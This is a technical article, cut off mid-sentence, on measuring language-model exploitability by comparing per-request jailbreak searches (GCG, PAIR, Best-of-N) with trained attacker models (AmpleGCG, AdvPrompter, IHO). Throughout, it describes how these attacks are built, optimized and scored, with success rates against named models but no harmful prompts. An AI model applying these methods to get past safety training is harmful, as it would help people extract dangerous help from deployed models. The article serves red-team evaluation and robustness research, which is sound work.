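# Trained attackers versus per-request search in measuring how exploitable a language model is

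## What is measured, and the two ways to measure it

Developers train language models to refuse requests for harmful help, for example with fraud or weapons. A user can often get the help anyway by rewording the request or surrounding it with other text. Researchers call such a prompt a jailbreak. Evaluators write jailbreaks to estimate how much harmful output a determined opponent could obtain from a model.

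Writing attack prompts by hand is slow, but evaluators can automate the work in two ways. In a per-request search, the evaluator runs an optimization from scratch for one harmful request, keeps the best prompt it finds and starts again for the next request. A trained attacker is a single model that takes any harmful request and writes attack prompts for it. After training, it needs little compute per request, but it may miss prompts that a dedicated search would find, and the evaluator would then report a model as safer than it is. How large that error is, and when an evaluator can accept it, depends first on what the two methods are meant to measure.

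### Expected harm and success rate

The *target model* is the language model under test. A *request* (many papers say "behavior"), written b, is one harmful task that the target should refuse. An *attack prompt*, written p, is the text that the evaluator sends to the target. A *judge*, which may be a model or a person, reads the response and scores how harmful it is as an answer to the request, from 0 to 1.

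As a harmless example, suppose a library trains a chatbot never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. The request is to name the murderer. When a reader asks directly, the chatbot refuses and the judge gives a score of 0. An evaluator then sends one reworded prompt ten times. The chatbot refuses six times (0), gives a strong hint once (0.5) and names the murderer three times (1), so the average score is 0.35.

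The ten responses differ because a language model samples its output at random. The natural measure of a prompt is therefore its expected harm, which Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, write as

$$H_b(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_M(\cdot \mid p)}\,[\,h(b, y)\,]$$

Here $P_M(\cdot \mid p)$ is the distribution of the target's responses y to the prompt p, and h is the judge. Evaluators can estimate this only by running the prompt repeatedly. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack prompt several times, with no chat history, and recording the proportion of runs that succeed.

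The worst case for a request is $\max_p H_b(p)$, the highest expected harm any prompt can produce. Nobody can compute it directly because there are too many possible prompts to try.

Papers more often report a success rate at N attempts, which is the share of requests for which at least one of N attack prompts draws a response that scores above a set threshold. Limbach and colleagues allow 512 target responses per request and set the threshold at 0.8, which would exclude the chatbot's hint. They set it that high because lower thresholds count more responses that human readers do not find harmful.

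Expected harm and success rate can rank prompts differently. A prompt whose responses always score 0.6 has higher expected harm than one whose responses score 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, but with a success threshold of 0.8, the first prompt's success rate is 0% and the second's is 50%.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that works 1% of the time, which has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They conclude that success rates at different $N$ estimate different quantities, and that comparing them gives little evidence about which attack is better.

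### Three optimization problems

*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) sets out the attacker's options as three optimization problems. The attacker may only append a string q to the request x, and tries to minimize a loss, $L(x, q, y)$, which is the sum of two terms. The first is low when the target model is likely to produce a chosen affirmative reply y, and it gives the most weight to the reply's opening words. The second is low when q reads like ordinary text.

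- **One string per request.** For each request separately, find $\min_q L(x, q, y)$. This is per-request search.
- **One string for all requests.** Find the single q that minimizes the sum of L over the whole set of requests. This is a universal attack.
- **One model for all requests.** Find the parameters θ of a model $q_\theta$ that minimize the sum of $L(x, q_\theta(x), y)$. The model can write a different string for each request, but it has one set of parameters for all of them. This is the trained attacker.

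Paulus and colleagues describe their model as a case of amortized optimization, in which solving many problems during training lets the model solve new ones of the same kind with little computation.

The loss stands in for harm, so for measurement it is clearer to put expected harm in its place and to maximize. Write $H_b(q)$ for the expected harm when the attacker appends q to request b, and average over n requests:

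$$V_{\text{universal}} = \max_q \frac{1}{n}\sum_b H_b(q)$$

$$V_{\text{trained}} = \max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_b H_b(q_\theta(b))$$

$$V_{\text{per-request}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b \max_q H_b(q)$$

The exact optima then obey $V_{\text{universal}} \le V_{\text{trained}} \le V_{\text{per-request}}$.

The upper inequality holds for each request b because the per-request maximum is taken over all the strings the trained attacker could output for b. It also holds if the attacker samples its strings at random, because an average over strings cannot exceed the maximum.

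The lower inequality assumes that, for every string q, some setting of θ makes the model output q whatever the request. The trained attacker can then do at least as well as the best universal string. It reaches the per-request value only if a single setting of θ produces a best string for every request.

Both inequalities also assume that each optimization finds its true optimum and that all three use the same requests, permitted strings and score. If the search can only append text while the trained attacker can rewrite the whole request, the inequalities may not hold.

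### A worked example

Suppose there are three requests and only three permitted strings, and the judge returns yes or no. Then $H_b(q)$ is the probability that one attempt succeeds.

| | String 1 | String 2 | String 3 | Best string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Request B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Request C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

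String 2 is the best universal attack, with an average of 0.60, although it is the best string for only one request, C. A perfect per-request search picks string 1 for A, string 3 for B and string 2 for C, and averages 0.80.

Suppose a trained attacker chooses the best strings for A and B but wrongly uses string 3 for C. Its average is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.70, so an evaluator who relied on it would understate the target's exploitability by 0.10. On request C it also does worse than the universal string, scoring 0.4 against 0.7. The ordering of the universal and trained optima applies to the average and need not hold for any single request.

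The attacker's average also depends on which request it gets wrong. If it had got B and C right and used string 3 for A, its average would be (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.53, below the universal attack. A real trained model might do this, but an optimally trained one would not, since it could do better by using string 2 for every request.

The number of attempts can also change the ranking. If each attack repeats its chosen string five times, the universal attack succeeds on 98.5% of requests on average, the trained attacker that errs on C on 97.4%, and the per-request choice on 99.9%. The trained attacker beats the universal string with one attempt but falls behind it with five, because repeated attempts favor an attack that does not do poorly on any request.

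### Why published figures can break the order

Limbach and colleagues report a case in which a trained attacker succeeded more often than per-request search. They trained one attacker per target on 60 requests and compared it on those same requests with GCG, a search that uses the target's gradients to choose which tokens to change. Against Qwen2.5-32B, the trained attacker succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 68%. Against a version of Llama 3 8B with a defense called Circuit Breakers, the figures were 62% and 0%.

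These results do not contradict the inequality. GCG stops well short of the true maximum, and it optimizes a different objective. It raises the probability of an affirmative opening, while the trained attacker learned from a judge's scores of whole responses. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, make the same criticism of optimization-based attacks in general, arguing that such a proxy cannot distinguish a cautious hedge from a fully harmful answer. The comparison by Limbach and colleagues therefore mixes the effect of sharing one attacker across requests with the effects of a different objective and a different optimizer. It shows that their attacker is stronger than GCG, but not that sharing leaves the attack as strong as it would otherwise be.

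Chance also affects the results. The two attacks scored 87% and 85% against Qwen2.5-7B, a difference of one request out of 60.

Judge errors can raise or lower the measured success rate. In their own human evaluation, Limbach and colleagues found that automated judges can overestimate the success rate by up to 213%. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two target models with the same true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. They warn that judge errors can also distort a comparison of two attacks on one target, for instance if one attack tends to elicit garbled responses that the judge wrongly marks as harmful.

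### Exploitability and the best response

Game theorists met this measurement problem earlier, in poker. A player may do well against every opponent it meets and still have a weakness that a different opponent could exploit. A *best response* is a strategy that earns as much as possible against one fixed opponent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, *exploitability* is the amount each player could gain by switching to a best response, averaged over the two players. It is zero exactly when neither player can gain by changing strategy, which is a Nash equilibrium.

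Calculating exploitability exactly requires, in the worst case, searching the entire game tree. Researchers have done this for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10^14 decision points. No-limit hold'em has around 10^160 and Go about 10^170, which is too many for an exact calculation.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2020) replaces the exact best response with a learned one. It freezes the player under evaluation, so the exploiter faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. An optimal solution to that problem is a best response. The exploiter trains a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and at each turn it runs a tree search guided by that network. When the opponent holds hidden cards, the search samples them according to their probability given the opponent's known strategy.

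The first tests of the exploiter used games where exact answers exist. Against an opponent that moves at random, it obtained 95% to 99% of the exact value in small card games and on small boards of the pursuit game Scotland Yard. Against near-equilibrium strategies in similar games, it obtained 94.9% to 99.9%. In limit hold'em, it reached 90% against a random opponent, while an older approximation with a hand-written rule for valuing positions reached about 65% against the same opponent. An evaluator with only the older method would have judged that opponent much less exploitable.

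The Go experiments show how far off an estimate can be. Timbers and colleagues trained two agents with the AlphaZero recipe, which combines self-play with search. The exploiter won roughly 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. They then trained the exploiter in stages against AlphaZero, starting with one search simulation per move and increasing to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Each stage continued from the previous stage's network. The estimate rose to around 90% because the exploiter's training had changed, and nothing in the earlier figures indicated that they were so low.

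*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) follows the same procedure, training fresh exploiters against frozen versions of an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In the three-player game, the exploiter's average reward fell from about 1.0 per round against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones. The paper describes its score as a lower bound and reports a check using a network with hidden layers four times the size, which found nothing more to exploit. The check rules out the possibility that the exploiter was too small, but it could not detect a shortfall like the one in Go, where the gain came from the training schedule.

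### What this means for language models

In a jailbreak evaluation, the target model is the frozen player and the attacker is the exploiter. A strategy in game theory chooses an action based on what the player knows when it moves, and the attacker knows the request before it chooses a prompt. The prompt for one request does not affect the score for the next, so an exact best response picks the best prompt for each request separately. Its value is $V_{\text{per-request}}$. There is no equilibrium value to subtract, because a target that refused everything would allow no harm.

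A trained attacker approximates that choice with a single model. A universal attack ignores what the attacker knows about the request. The exploiter in the Timbers experiments fits neither category entirely, since it runs a new search at every move. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says this design is appealing because it combines a network's ability to generalize with computation at the time of play.

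Timbers and colleagues state that approximate exploitability is a lower bound on the true value, and equals it only when the learned response is as good as an exact best response. This applies to per-request search as much as to trained attackers, because no practical search covers every prompt. A high success rate shows that the target is exploitable, if the judge is right, but a low rate may come from a robust target or a weak attack, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the rate alone.

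Evaluators can tighten the bound by running several attacks and keeping the best prompt for each request. They should then score the chosen prompts again on fresh responses, because the highest of many scores is often partly due to luck, and using it directly would inflate the estimate, possibly past the true value.

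## Searching for an attack on each request

Evaluators judge how much a trained attacker misses by comparing it with per-request search. If the search is weak, the trained attacker can match it and still miss most of what a strong opponent would find. Existing searches differ widely in design and have different weaknesses.

### Gradient-guided token search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the request as it is and appends a string q of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). It then changes the string one token at a time to minimize

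$$L_b(q) = -\log P_M(y_b^* \mid b, q)$$

Here $y_b^*$ is a fixed opening sentence in which the target agrees to request b and restates it. For the library chatbot, the sentence would agree to name the murderer. Zou and colleagues expected a target that begins this way to go on to answer. They made the opening restate the request because a search that aimed only for an agreeing first word could elicit that word by changing the subject.

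GCG needs access to the target's weights. At each step it uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would lower the loss, computes the exact loss for 512 promising ones and keeps the best. A run of 500 steps evaluates about 256,000 strings for a single request. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports a running time of nearly two hours on an A100 graphics processor.

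### Refinement by a language model

Chao and colleagues proposed PAIR, a search that takes much less compute and replaces the gradient with a second language model. This attacker model writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge assesses whether the response is harmful. If the judge classifies it as harmless, the attacker model receives the prompt, the response and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. PAIR needs only the target's text responses, and it optimizes the judge's verdict directly.

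PAIR uses an attacker model but is still a per-request search, because the attacker's weights never change and nothing from the conversation about one request carries over to the next.

By default, PAIR runs 30 separate conversations of at most three attempts each, or up to 90 queries per request. Against Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, PAIR needed an average of 34 seconds and about $0.03 to find a successful prompt.

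While the target keeps refusing, the attacker model can't tell from a yes-or-no verdict which prompts came closer to succeeding. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each prompt with the same kind of loss as GCG. Computing this loss requires the target's token probabilities but no gradients. One model writes prompts from a set of instructions, another explains why some prompts have a lower loss than others, and a third uses that explanation to revise the instructions. The search keeps the 32 best sets of instructions and returns to an earlier one when revisions bring no progress. Each request takes 240 target responses and 1,920 further loss computations, plus the calls to the three helper models.

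The extra signal helps most when the attacker model is weak. Against Llama 3 8B, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker model, Adversarial Reasoning succeeded on 64% of 50 requests and PAIR on 20%. With the stronger Mixtral as the attacker model, the success rates were 88% and 66%. A PAIR result therefore depends on the attacker model as well as the target, so an evaluator should report both.

### Repeated random variation

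In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the characters of a request, such as their capitalization, and sent each version to the target once. This method, Best-of-N, does not optimize anything. It stops when the judge labels a response harmful or after N attempts. Like PAIR, it needs only the target's responses.

With up to 10,000 attempts per request, Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of 159 requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models in 2024. With 100 attempts per request, it succeeded on 41% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of 100 attempts against GPT-4o at $9. This presumably covers all 159 requests, which would be about 6 cents per request, because they report it alongside a success rate for the whole set.

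The prompts that Best-of-N finds are unreliable. Successful text prompts produced a harmful response only about 30% of the time on average when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. But the random changes do help. With 500 attempts, success rates were 3.5 to 22 times as high as when the researchers repeated the request unchanged, depending on the target.

Because the attempts do not depend on each other, an evaluator can calculate the success rate for any smaller budget from one stored run. If $k_b$ of M stored attempts on request b succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N of them contains at least one success is

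$$1 - \binom{M-k_b}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

If two of 100 stored attempts succeeded, for example, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 19%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this formula, warns that the result describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts are genuinely different. Sending one fixed prompt ten times to a target that always gives the same response amounts to one attempt. The formula also doesn't suit GCG or PAIR, where each attempt builds on the earlier ones.

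### Why the best prompt found is not the worst case

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, GCG evaluates 256,000 of about 10^90 possible 20-token strings. Because it changes one token at a time, it can get stuck at a string that only changing several tokens at once would improve.

Zou and colleagues' results suggest that their separate searches missed some attacks that would have worked. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, separate searches succeeded on 56% of 100 requests. A single universal string, optimized on 25 requests, succeeded on 84% of 100 different ones. Perfect separate searches would have done at least as well as this string on the same requests. The two sets of 100 may have differed in difficulty, but they came from the same benchmark, and chance can't explain a gap of 28 points.

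The choice of search procedure matters just as much. Zou and colleagues also tried to make Vicuna-7B produce 100 exact harmful strings, running each of four methods for 500 steps. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings. AutoPrompt, which differs mainly in picking one position in advance at each step, succeeded on 25%. Two older methods succeeded on none.

The objective is also only a proxy for harm, since a model can open by agreeing and then give a useless answer, or open differently and give a harmful one. In Adversarial Reasoning, the loss stayed high against the Circuit Breakers version of Llama 3 8B, yet the attack succeeded on 44% of requests. The harmful responses did not begin with the chosen sentence, and some refused before complying.

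Finally, every search restricts the form of the attack, which can greatly affect its success rate. GCG can only append tokens, and Best-of-N can only alter the characters of the request. When Sabbaghi and colleagues tested R2D2, a model trained to resist token-level attacks, GCG succeeded on 0% of requests and PAIR, which writes readable prompts, succeeded on 98%. But against the ordinary Llama 3 8B, a random token search that started from a handwritten template succeeded on 100%, while Adversarial Reasoning, which also writes readable prompts, succeeded on 88%.

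An opponent who has the model's weights can change its input vectors directly instead of searching for text. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) optimizes the vectors that the target model uses to represent the words of the request. The changes are so small that converting each vector back to the nearest token restores the original text. On four open models, this method did better than three other searches, including a version of GCG. Users who can only send text to a hosted model cannot mount this attack, so it belongs only in the estimate of exploitability for a model with public weights.

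### Optimization or repeated sampling?

Most searches make many attempts as they run, so a high success rate does not show that the search improved its prompts. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, separated the effect of making more attempts from the effect of improving the prompts. They ran five searches on the first 100 requests of the HarmBench benchmark: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves handwritten templates), BEAST (which builds a suffix by beam search) and REINFORCE-GCG (which uses a judge's scores in the objective). They stored every intermediate prompt, sampled many responses to each, and counted a response as a success if it scored above 0.5.

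The targets were four open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Two had extra protection: Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, and a version of Llama 2 7B trained to resume refusing after it has begun to comply.

Sampling a response took far less computation than an optimization step. One step used as much computation as sampling 35 responses for PAIR, 92 for GCG and 392 for REINFORCE-GCG. A 250-step GCG run therefore uses as much computation as sampling about 23,000 responses, but the standard procedure samples only one, at the end.

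To test whether optimization helped, Beyer and colleagues compared the prompt at each step with the first prompt, using 50 responses for each. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts as the search went on. AutoDAN found better prompts against the Circuit Breakers model and BEAST did against Llama 3.1 8B, but neither method improved its prompts in general. AutoDAN had little room to improve against the two unprotected models because its templates already worked well on them at the first step.

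Beyer and colleagues also sent the requests without any attack. The table sets those results beside the results for GCG.

| Target | No attack, 1 response | No attack, 1,000 responses | GCG, 1 response | GCG, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 45% | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 61% | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 1% | 9% | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra training | 0% | 9% | 6% | 37% |

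On Llama 3.1 8B, repeating the plain request 1,000 times came within four percentage points of GCG with 50 responses and used less than a twentieth of the computation. On the Llama 2 model, plain repetition reached only 9%, so most of GCG's success there came from optimization. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the paper has a second set of GCG results, which gives 87%, 79%, 11% and 52% for the last column. In those results, optimization adds considerably more on three of the four targets.

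The number of responses per prompt can also reverse a ranking of targets. Gemma 3 1B looks more robust than Llama 3.1 8B with one response to each GCG prompt, but less robust with 50, because it more often gives rare but severe responses.

The scores divided responses roughly into refusals, compliant answers of little use, and harmful answers. As GCG ran, refusals became rarer, but the share of harmful answers among responses that weren't refusals stayed almost constant on every target except the Llama 2 model.

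GCG's objective rewards only agreement, which seems to explain this. But REINFORCE-GCG rewards harmfulness directly and showed much the same pattern, even when Beyer and colleagues used the same judge for both the search and the final scores. They have no explanation for this result. Replacing the proxy with a judge's score may therefore not be enough to make a search find more harmful answers.

### Checks before relying on a search

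An evaluator can test for most of these weaknesses. The simplest check is to plot success against the amount of computation used. One of Limbach and colleagues' criteria for a good attack is that it keeps improving as the evaluator uses more computation, because otherwise it cannot approach the worst case. But if each step of the search adds a response from the target, the curve rises even when the later prompts are no better than the first. The evaluator should therefore take prompts from several points in the run, sample the same number of fresh responses to each, and include the unmodified request as a baseline.

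Restarts show whether the outcome depends on where the search began. If three runs from different random starts each break a different 40% of the requests, each run is getting stuck on requests that another run can break. In Li and colleagues' method, when a pass fails, the next one restarts from the original request with a different objective, because continuing from the failed solution could keep the search in the same unproductive region. Restarts also use up search budget, so they are fairly compared with a single run of the same total length. For PAIR, Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones.

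A second search method should differ from the first in both its objective and the attack format it permits. For example, on the Circuit Breakers version of Llama 3 8B, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured success rates of 2% with GCG, 22% with PAIR and 44% with Adversarial Reasoning. Hughes and colleagues reached 52% on the same model with Best-of-N, although they used different requests and allowed up to 10,000 attempts. Random token search scored 0%, so pairing it with GCG, another token-level search, would have given two similar results that both underestimated how exploitable the model is.

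The evaluator can check the search with little extra compute by trying one universal string on every request. Wherever that string does better than the search under the same rules, the search has missed a stronger attack.

The last check is to run the search on a target known to be weak. GCG succeeded on 99% of individual requests against Vicuna-7B in the original experiments, so a very low rate there would suggest a fault in the code or settings. For example, Sabbaghi and colleagues could not reproduce the results of another attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, with its official code because the attacker model did not produce the expected output. Recording that failure as a 0% success rate would have overstated the target's robustness.

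The evaluator has to run this check in their own set-up, because published success rates for the same search on the same model vary widely. For GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues report 56%, Sabbaghi and colleagues 32%, and Chao and colleagues 2%, with different requests and judges. Passing the check shows only that the search works on an easy target. GCG reached 44% on the ordinary Llama 3 8B but 2% on the protected version in the same tests.

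### Reading a flat curve

When success stops rising with budget, more of the same procedure is unlikely to help within the range tested, but a different procedure may still succeed. Sabbaghi and colleagues extended PAIR from three rounds to 15 against Llama-2-7B, and it broke only two more requests. With the same target and attacker model, Adversarial Reasoning reached a 60% success rate, against 34% for PAIR, and 37% of its successful attacks came after the third round. PAIR's success rate had levelled off because PAIR had stopped finding useful changes. Chao and colleagues saw its performance drop in conversations of more than 50 rounds, where the attacker model began to repeat itself.

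Grading errors can also flatten the success curve. In the Best-of-N experiments, success against Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appeared to level off at large N. On some requests, the search had stopped when the automated judge reported a success that human graders later rejected. Nobody resumed the search on these requests, so they counted as failures at every larger N.

If n independent attempts all fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the success probability per attempt is below roughly 3/n. This upper bound is about 3% after 100 failures and about 0.03% after 10,000. It applies only to the kind of variation that the evaluator tried, and it assumes that the judge does not miss harmful responses. The calculation does not work for GCG and PAIR, because their attempts are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

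Extrapolating beyond the tested budget is riskier. Hughes and colleagues modeled S(N), the success rate at N attempts, with the curve $-\log S(N) = aN^{-b}$. They fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the rate at 10,000. For text requests, the average error was 4.4 percentage points, and the predictions were consistently too low for targets with high final rates.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. It also argues that the faster, exponential approach to 100% that others have reported at large N is consistent with the datasets having a limited number of requests. After N attempts on each of n requests, the failure rate is the average of $(1-s_b)^N$, where $s_b$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds on request b. At large N, the hardest request dominates this average, and the failure rate then falls exponentially if that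 request can be broken at all. The success rate at large N therefore depends on a few difficult requests, and an evaluator has to run the attempts to find out what it is.

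## Training one attacker for many requests

A trained attacker stores what worked on one request in its weights and can reuse it on others. How well the attacker measures exploitability depends largely on its training signal, and published methods differ most in that signal.

### Copying successful searches

In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) trained an attacker to imitate GCG, the gradient-guided search. GCG normally returns only the string with the lowest loss, but Liao and Sun kept every candidate string from the search and tried them all on the target. On 30 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, the lowest-loss string worked for 20%, and at least one candidate worked for 77%. Some low-loss strings failed because the first word of the chosen reply was still unlikely, so the target opened with a refusal and kept refusing.

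Two automatic checks removed the strings that had failed. Liao and Sun then fine-tuned a language model to give the remaining strings a high probability:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(b,q) \in D} \log A_\theta(q \mid b)$$

Here D is the set of pairs (b, q) in which the string q worked on the request b, and $A_\theta(q \mid b)$ is the probability that the attacker writes q when given b.

This kind of training needs no further contact with the target, but the attacker learns only from the strings the search found, so requests the search never broke provide no examples. Liao and Sun searched on 445 requests and trained on the 318 for which they had strings that worked on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. The search had failed against Llama 2 on the other 127.

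The test set included 56 of those 127 requests to check whether the attacker could break them anyway. With 100 strings per request, the attacker broke 96% of them, so what it had learned from easier requests carried over. The separate searches had also been weak, since a set of 257 universal strings, which GCG had optimized on several requests at once, broke 80% of the same 56.

These results are for 2023 models and fairly lenient checks. When Limbach and colleagues ran AmpleGCG on eight other targets with 512 attempts and a stricter judge, it succeeded on at most 25% of requests for any target.

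### Alternating search and training

In AmpleGCG, the search ends before training begins. Paulus and colleagues alternate between the two in AdvPrompter. For each training request, they first search for a string

$$q_b = \arg\min_q \; L(b, q, y) - \lambda \log A_\theta(q \mid b)$$

Here L is AdvPrompter's loss from the first section. The second term favors strings that the current attacker might already write, which are easier for it to learn. Paulus and colleagues then fine-tune the attacker on these strings, as in imitation, and search again with the improved attacker.

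The search uses the attacker to build a string one token at a time. At each step, it samples 48 candidates for the next token from the attacker and computes the loss for each, which requires the target's token probabilities but not its gradients. As the attacker improves, so do its candidates and the strings the search finds. Early in training, these strings were worse than those from a slower gradient-guided search for readable text (also called AutoDAN, but unrelated to the template method above). Later they were as good or better.

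Paulus and colleagues used this indirect method because they could not easily minimize the loss by gradient descent on the attacker's weights. The attacker outputs discrete tokens, which block the gradient. Even with a workaround, changing an early token alters the context for all later ones, which makes training unstable.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids the blocked gradient. The attacker writes a prompt and receives a reward, and training then updates its weights to make prompts with higher-than-expected rewards more likely. Paulus and colleagues tried this with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and a reward that rose as the loss fell.

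On a single request, PPO produced a string that broke Vicuna-7B. On the full training set of 312 requests, the loss fell much less than with the alternating method, and the success rate did not improve. Paulus and colleagues suggest that PPO struggled because the attacker has about 32,000 tokens to choose from at every step and very few strings succeed, so useful rewards are rare. By contrast, developers who use PPO to align a model usually start with one whose responses are already mostly good.

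The success on one request suggests that the code worked and that the difficulty came from training on many requests. But the paper lists only one set of PPO settings, so that difficulty is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

Jailbreak-R1, which Guo and colleagues published in 2025, is evidence that training one attacker for many requests can work. The attacker learns from a judge's score of the target's response. Limbach and colleagues describe its pipeline as having seed data, several training stages and auxiliary models, so the attacker does not have to discover everything from rare rewards. In their comparison on training requests, the published Jailbreak-R1 attacker was the strongest existing method on five of eight targets, although they had not retrained it for any of those targets. Its main drawback is that this kind of reinforcement learning needs fresh responses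 from the target at every update.

### Preference optimization in cycles

Limbach and colleagues use each batch of responses for many updates. They call their method Indirect Harmfulness Optimization, or IHO. The attacker is a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the context on both sides. Its objective is

$$\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_b \mathbb{E}_{p \sim A_\theta(\cdot \mid b)}\,[\,H_b(p)\,]$$

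This is the trained attacker's problem from the first section, for an attacker that samples its prompts at random. Limbach and colleagues cannot maximize it directly, so they train the attacker to prefer prompts that scored well over prompts that scored badly. They repeat the following cycle six times:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts for 60 training requests, or about 256 per request. The target responds to each, and the judge scores the response.
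2. For each request, the highest-scoring 3% of prompts (about eight) become preferred examples, provided that they score at least 0.35. The same number of lowest-scoring prompts become rejected examples.
3. The attacker trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected prompt until its average score stops rising.
4. The improved attacker writes a new set of prompts for the next cycle.

For a preferred prompt $p^+$ and a rejected prompt $p^-$, training minimizes

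$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{A_\theta(p^+ \mid b)}{A_0(p^+ \mid b)} - \log\frac{A_\theta(p^- \mid b)}{A_0(p^- \mid b)}\right]\right)$$

where $A_0$ is the original model and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred prompt becomes more likely, relative to the original model, and the rejected one less likely. A larger β keeps the attacker closer to the original model. This technique is called direct preference optimization. It requires only the target's text responses, so an evaluator can also apply it to a target behind a content filter.

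The method needs repeated cycles because training on one set of examples soon stops improving the attacker. In single-request tests, average harm stopped rising after about 120 passes through the data. A new set comes from a stronger attacker, so its best prompts are better than the previous ones. It may also include the first usable examples for a request on which the earlier attacker failed.

The original model had no chat training, and many of its rejected prompts were empty or gibberish. Limbach and colleagues suspect that part of the attacker's improvement in the first cycle comes from learning to write coherent prompts, so a steep rise in its score at that stage is weak evidence of how strong it will become.

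### Sampling without attack training

Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, skip attack training. Their method, Inpainting, uses an existing diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt as easily as a response. They fix the response they want, and the model fills in a prompt that could have led to it. At every step, they restore the chosen response in case the model has altered it.

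The method works to the extent that prompts that are likely under the model also break the target. Lüdke and colleagues expect some overlap because language models learn from much of the same internet text. For the same reason, they expect one set of prompts to work on many targets. Because the model never trains on harmful requests, it cannot overfit to them. It cannot adapt to the target either, so if a target resists its usual prompts, the evaluator can only draw more samples.

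Inpainting is a useful baseline for trained attackers such as IHO, which Limbach and colleagues built on the same diffusion model. On the training requests for Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, the success rate was 32% with Inpainting and 62% with IHO. This difference only roughly measures the effect of training because the two attacks also used different prompt lengths. Limbach and colleagues also found a bug in the original Inpainting code, which its developers have since fixed, so evaluators should check which version produced a published result.

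### Which requests and which target

An evaluator needs to know how the attacker performs on requests it has not seen, and the result depends on how the evaluator splits the data between training and testing. Limbach and colleagues split 100 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, using six from each of its ten categories for training and four for testing. Every test request therefore belongs to a category the attacker trained on, so this split tests whether the attacker can handle new requests of a familiar kind.

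Testing a trained attacker on unfamiliar kinds of requests means leaving whole categories out of training or using another benchmark. Liao and Sun used MaliciousInstruct, which covers different harms and phrases its requests as questions. AmpleGCG still succeeded on 99% of these requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 200 strings per request.

Small test sets make any such result uncertain. If an attacker's true success rate is 70%, its measured rate on 40 requests has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Two equally good attackers tested on separate sets of 40 would often differ by ten points. The sets can also differ in difficulty. Limbach and colleagues found that other attacks tended to score higher on the held-out requests too, and concluded that those requests were slightly easier.

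The evaluator also needs a separate set of validation requests for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. If they use the test requests for this, the final score will be too high. Paulus and colleagues split the 520 requests of the AdvBench benchmark into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

The training target matters as much as the choice of requests. Limbach and colleagues found that their attackers transferred well between targets of similar robustness. Attackers trained on weakly defended targets were ineffective against robust ones, and those trained on robust targets lost effectiveness when used on weaker ones.

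If an evaluator trains an attacker on model A and uses it on both A and B, model B may look safer only because the attacker never adapted to it. A fair comparison requires training a separate attacker for each model, with the same procedure and budget.

### When hard requests provide no signal

Training on many requests at once tends to favor the easy ones. Suppose the attacker has two possible prompts for a request, one that works and one that doesn't, and picks the working one with probability s. If z is the log-odds of that choice, then

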